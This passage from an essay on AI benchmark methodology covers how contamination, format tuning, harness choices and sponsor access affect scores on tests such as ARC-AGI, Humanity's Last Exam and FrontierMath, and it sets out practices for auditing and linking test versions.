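If a fifth of the public items have leaked and a model gets 95% of those and 50% of the others right, it scores 59% on the public set and 50% on the private set. This 9-point gap can easily go undetected if the private set is small. With 2,000 public items, the margin of error for the gap is about 10 percentage points with 100 private items and about 5 with 400.

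The gap may also exist because the public items are easier. To check, the evaluator can run a model that finished training before the test came out. If that model also scores 9 points higher on the public items, leaks probably don't explain the gap.

Tuning is harder to detect because it can raise scores on private items too. In each puzzle of the first two ARC-AGI tests, the test taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that models can now overfit to private puzzles if these are too similar to the public ones. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning used ARC's colour code, treating 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned the code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC puzzles, but the researchers say they can't measure the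 effect on its score or tell whether it was deliberate.

Developers can also tune to a test by keeping the best of several results, as with the variants that Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena. This can raise a score even when the selection rule is disclosed. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, ran each of the test's public games once, reran those that scored below 80 with a different model or setting, and kept the higher score. If a model scores 100 on a game half the time and 60 the other half, its average is 80. Rerunning the low scores and keeping the better result raises the average to 90, although the model hasn't changed.

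Results on public games may not carry over to hidden ones. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that one contest entrant called public games an unreliable guide to the hidden leaderboard.

These patterns can help to tell the causes of a higher score apart:

| Cause | Leaked items | New items in the same format | Other tests of the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | higher | little change | little change |
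| Tuning to the format | higher | higher | little change |
| Real improvement | higher | higher | higher |

When a test is saturated, scores bunch together near the top. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries from June to November 2026 that all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles they still fail may be ambiguous or faulty, so somebody should read those puzzles before treating the last 1.5% as a challenge.

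### Private sets and public streams

Keeping items private slows contamination, but testing a commercial model usually requires sending the items to the developer's servers. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" puzzles for such tests, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that some may leak. The organisers use another 120 fully private puzzles for the final scores in a competition whose entries can run without a connection to any developer.

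Even the fully private puzzles have become less useful as a test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on them rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% a year later. Leaks are an unlikely explanation, but entrants had plenty of practice with the format, and in 2026 they made 98,208 entries to the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 competitions. Each score an entrant sees reveals a little about the hidden items, which is a good reason to use one set for the running leaderboard and another for the final result, as ARC Prize does.

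A small private set written by experts has the same strengths and weaknesses. Few people see it, and every model gets the same questions, but it is expensive to renew. Replacing 50 items costs $15,000 at the $300 per item assumed earlier, while 50 crowd items cost $600 at $12 each, so an evaluator can afford a new crowd batch every month. A developer cannot have trained a model on questions written after the model was finished, although some of those questions will be rewordings of older ones.

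The difficulty of a public stream changes, however, because contributors come and go and learn what makes models fail. Suppose model A scores 70% on the March batch and model B scores 74% on the June batch. If an older reference model scores 50% in March and 57% in June, the June questions are probably easier, and B may be no better than A. At least one reference model should be open-weight, since a company can alter or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. The batches also need to be large, because even with 500 items in each, the margin of error for the change in the reference model's score is about 6 percentage points.

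For a test of medicine advice, the pharmacists' private set could be the fixed standard for comparing models, while relatives' questions could reveal new kinds of mistake. Once a batch is no longer needed, the evaluator can publish it.

### What a rising score includes

When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported that it scored 74.2% with tools. The 66-point difference is a poor measure of how much the models themselves improved.

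The first score was artificially low because the organisers kept questions that leading models failed. Tools then raised scores by an unknown amount. A model with web access can look up facts, and it may find a public exam question with its answer. To separate these effects, an evaluator would run both the old and new models with and without tools, then repeat the comparison on the exam's private questions.

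Much of the rise is probably still real, since leading models also do well on unpublished problems such as those in TheoPhysEval. A score of 74.2% may also be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears. If 18% of the exam's answer keys were wrong, as experts' disagreement on one subset might imply, even a perfect model would score little more than 82%.

ARC-AGI-3 shows the effect of the test setup more clearly. It consists of games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. A model gets full marks if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, this baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed the level, from a group of about 500 members of the public.

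At the launch in March 2026, the best verified score was 0.51%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better, with 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Then scores rose quickly on ARC Prize's own setup:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% |
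| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% |

Test conditions vary even within this series. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports a change to the default prompt, which now explicitly invites a model to carry notes forward. The Opus 4.8 run also exceeded the $10,000 testing limit, while Astra's best run on the standard setup later cost $26,098. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window left time to test only one level of reasoning effort.

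The larger dispute concerned the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. In July, OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and compressed the history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model produced a sixth as much output, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). These figures appear to be for the public games, on which Zeng and colleagues also give Sol's official score as 13.3%.

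ARC Prize replied that it avoids settings specific to one provider so that comparisons are fair, as The Decoder reports. Since September it has published scores for both the standard harness and a "provider adapter", which uses the developer's own memory features. The choice changes the order of the leading models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
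| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable without labeling the setup, but this is presumably the adapter score. The same column lists Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness, so anyone comparing scores in the column will attribute some of the adapter's effect to better models.

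The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the harness too much credit. Similar memory settings raised Sol only to 38.3%, while GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with its adapter, so the harness can't be the whole explanation. The adapter mainly saves the model from having to work out the game again after each move, and it doesn't tell the model how to play. Zeng and colleagues' harness does more. It has the model write each game's rules as a program and test that program's predictions, so its designers deserve more of the credit for the result.

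The harness's effect also depends on the model's reasoning effort. At its highest effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, a difference of about 36 points. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, a difference of about 80 points. The standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions, and the adapter score is better for estimating what a customer can get from one of them. A chart of progress should use the same type of score throughout.

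### Who owned FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 but disclosed OpenAI's support only around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, and didn't explain then who owned the problems or who could see them. Contributors and other researchers objected in January 2025. In an early reply to a forum post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material for training. One commenter advised getting that agreement in writing.

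Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had access to the statements and solutions, except for 50 held-out problems that Epoch AI was still finalising. For those, OpenAI would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

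Epoch AI had also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. But the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, and many of them didn't know. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part, and to publish the same information.

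Nothing in this account shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer can benefit from access without training on the problems, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model. Problem statements are useful even without solutions, since a company can pay mathematicians to solve the problems.

The held-out set is a partial remedy. If both parts are equally difficult and access to the shared problems hasn't helped a developer's model, it should do equally well on both. But with 250 shared problems and 50 held-out ones, the margin of error for the difference is about 15 points. If a model scores 60% on the shared problems and 50% on the held-out ones, it may have benefited from access, or the gap may be due to chance.

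Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had commissioned still harder problems. When OpenAI later reported that Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level, readers needed to know which solutions the company had been able to see. Astra failed only about one problem in 50, so if Tier 4 includes a sizeable held-out portion, Astra must have solved nearly all of that too, and access to the other solutions couldn't explain the result.

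*Open open benchmarks* (Ericson, 2025), a post on a forum for mathematicians who use proof-checking software, suggests building tests without non-disclosure agreements. That would have prevented this dispute, but fully public problems leak sooner. Only 12 FrontierMath problems are public, according to Our World in Data. It is reasonable to keep the problems secret, but the terms on which people write and use them should be public.

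Before contributors write anything, evaluators should tell them who is paying, who will own their items, who will see the answers and whether anyone may train on them. Some mathematicians might ask for more money or refuse to help a particular company. If the terms change later, contributors should be able to withdraw items that the evaluator hasn't yet handed over. People whose chatbot questions become test items need the same information in plainer language, because a woman who asks about her father's medication may not expect a company to keep the question for years.

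A sponsor can own the test items without controlling the results. The contract should let the evaluator test any model, publish unfavourable scores, correct mistakes and show the items to an independent auditor. It should state any ban on training on the items, and extend that ban to using them to choose between versions of a model. Anyone who publishes a score should disclose who funded the test and which developers have had access to the questions or answers, so that readers comparing two companies know whether either had seen the test.

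### Linking an old version to a new one

When evaluators replace old items with harder ones, scores fall even if the models haven't changed. To compare the two versions, they can keep some of the old items in the new one.

Suppose the pharmacists' new test keeps 40 items from the old one. The item response formula from earlier, with discrimination set to 1, calculates a model's chance of a correct answer from its skill minus the item's difficulty. Because only this difference matters, each version can set its own average difficulty at 0. The common items have an average difficulty of 0.4 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one, where they are easier than the new items. The scales therefore differ by 0.9, so adding 0.9 to a skill on the new scale converts it to the old one.

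To keep the arithmetic simple, treat every item in a version as having that version's average difficulty:

| | Score on the version it took | Skill on that scale | Skill on the old scale | Expected score on the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (old version) | 80% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Model B (new version) | 75% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 88% |

B has the lower raw score but is the better model.

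This result depends on the common items, whose individual shifts between the scales will vary. If those shifts have a standard deviation of 0.6, their average over 40 items has a standard error of 0.6/√40, or about 0.09. That puts B's expected score on the old version between 86% and 90%. With only five common items, the range would be 81% to 93%. These ranges don't include the models' own sampling errors.

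Leaks are especially harmful here because the common items are the oldest. If newer models have seen them, the items will look too easy, perhaps averaging −1.0 on the new scale instead of −0.5. The evaluator would then add 1.4 instead of 0.9 and estimate that B would score 92% on the old version. Common items should stay private, and any whose difficulty has shifted far more than the rest shouldn't count towards the link.

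Linking makes sense only if both versions measure the same ability. Humanity's Last Exam and its refined version, HLE-Diamond, are similar enough to try it. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are not, because ARC-AGI-2 contains static puzzles and ARC-AGI-3 contains games that a player has to explore. According to Faisal, ARC Prize is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Its scores will need a separate chart.

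### Running the test from year to year

An evaluator could replace a quarter of the items each year. Before retiring the old version, the evaluator should run several models of different strengths, including the open-weight reference, on both versions with the same setup. The results can be used to link scores between the two versions and to check whether a change in the harness has moved the scores.

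Every version of the test should report separate scores for the pharmacists' and relatives' questions, because a combined score can hide differences between them. If scores rise by 15 points on the relatives' published questions but by only 2 on the pharmacists' private ones, the evaluator should look for leaks before announcing progress. The gap may also have arisen because the relatives' questions were closer to what the models learned next, so testing the models on new questions from relatives is a fairer check than comparing the two groups.

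Each correction belongs in a public log, with the item's number, the date, the reason and the effect on every model's score. The log doesn't have to reveal a private item's text. If the evaluator has stored the models' responses, it can easily mark them again with the corrected answer key. Changes to prompts, tools, time limits and spending limits belong in the same log, since any of them can raise or lower a score.

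Corrections can also introduce bias. A developer with access to the answer key has a strong incentive to report errors that lowered its model's score, but none to report errors that raised it. Whenever a developer disputes a batch of items, the evaluator should also have an expert check a random sample of the items that the developer's model passed.

The evaluator should publish the rule for retiring items before the results are in, or they may be tempted to drop questions that a favoured model fails. For example, the rule might remove an item from the ranking once nine of the ten latest models pass it in all five runs, or once its answer appears online. The evaluator should remove items with no defensible answer key from the test altogether. The question about warfarin and co-trimoxazole would move to a separate safety set that every new model must still take, with occasional rewording in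 case models have memorised the old version.
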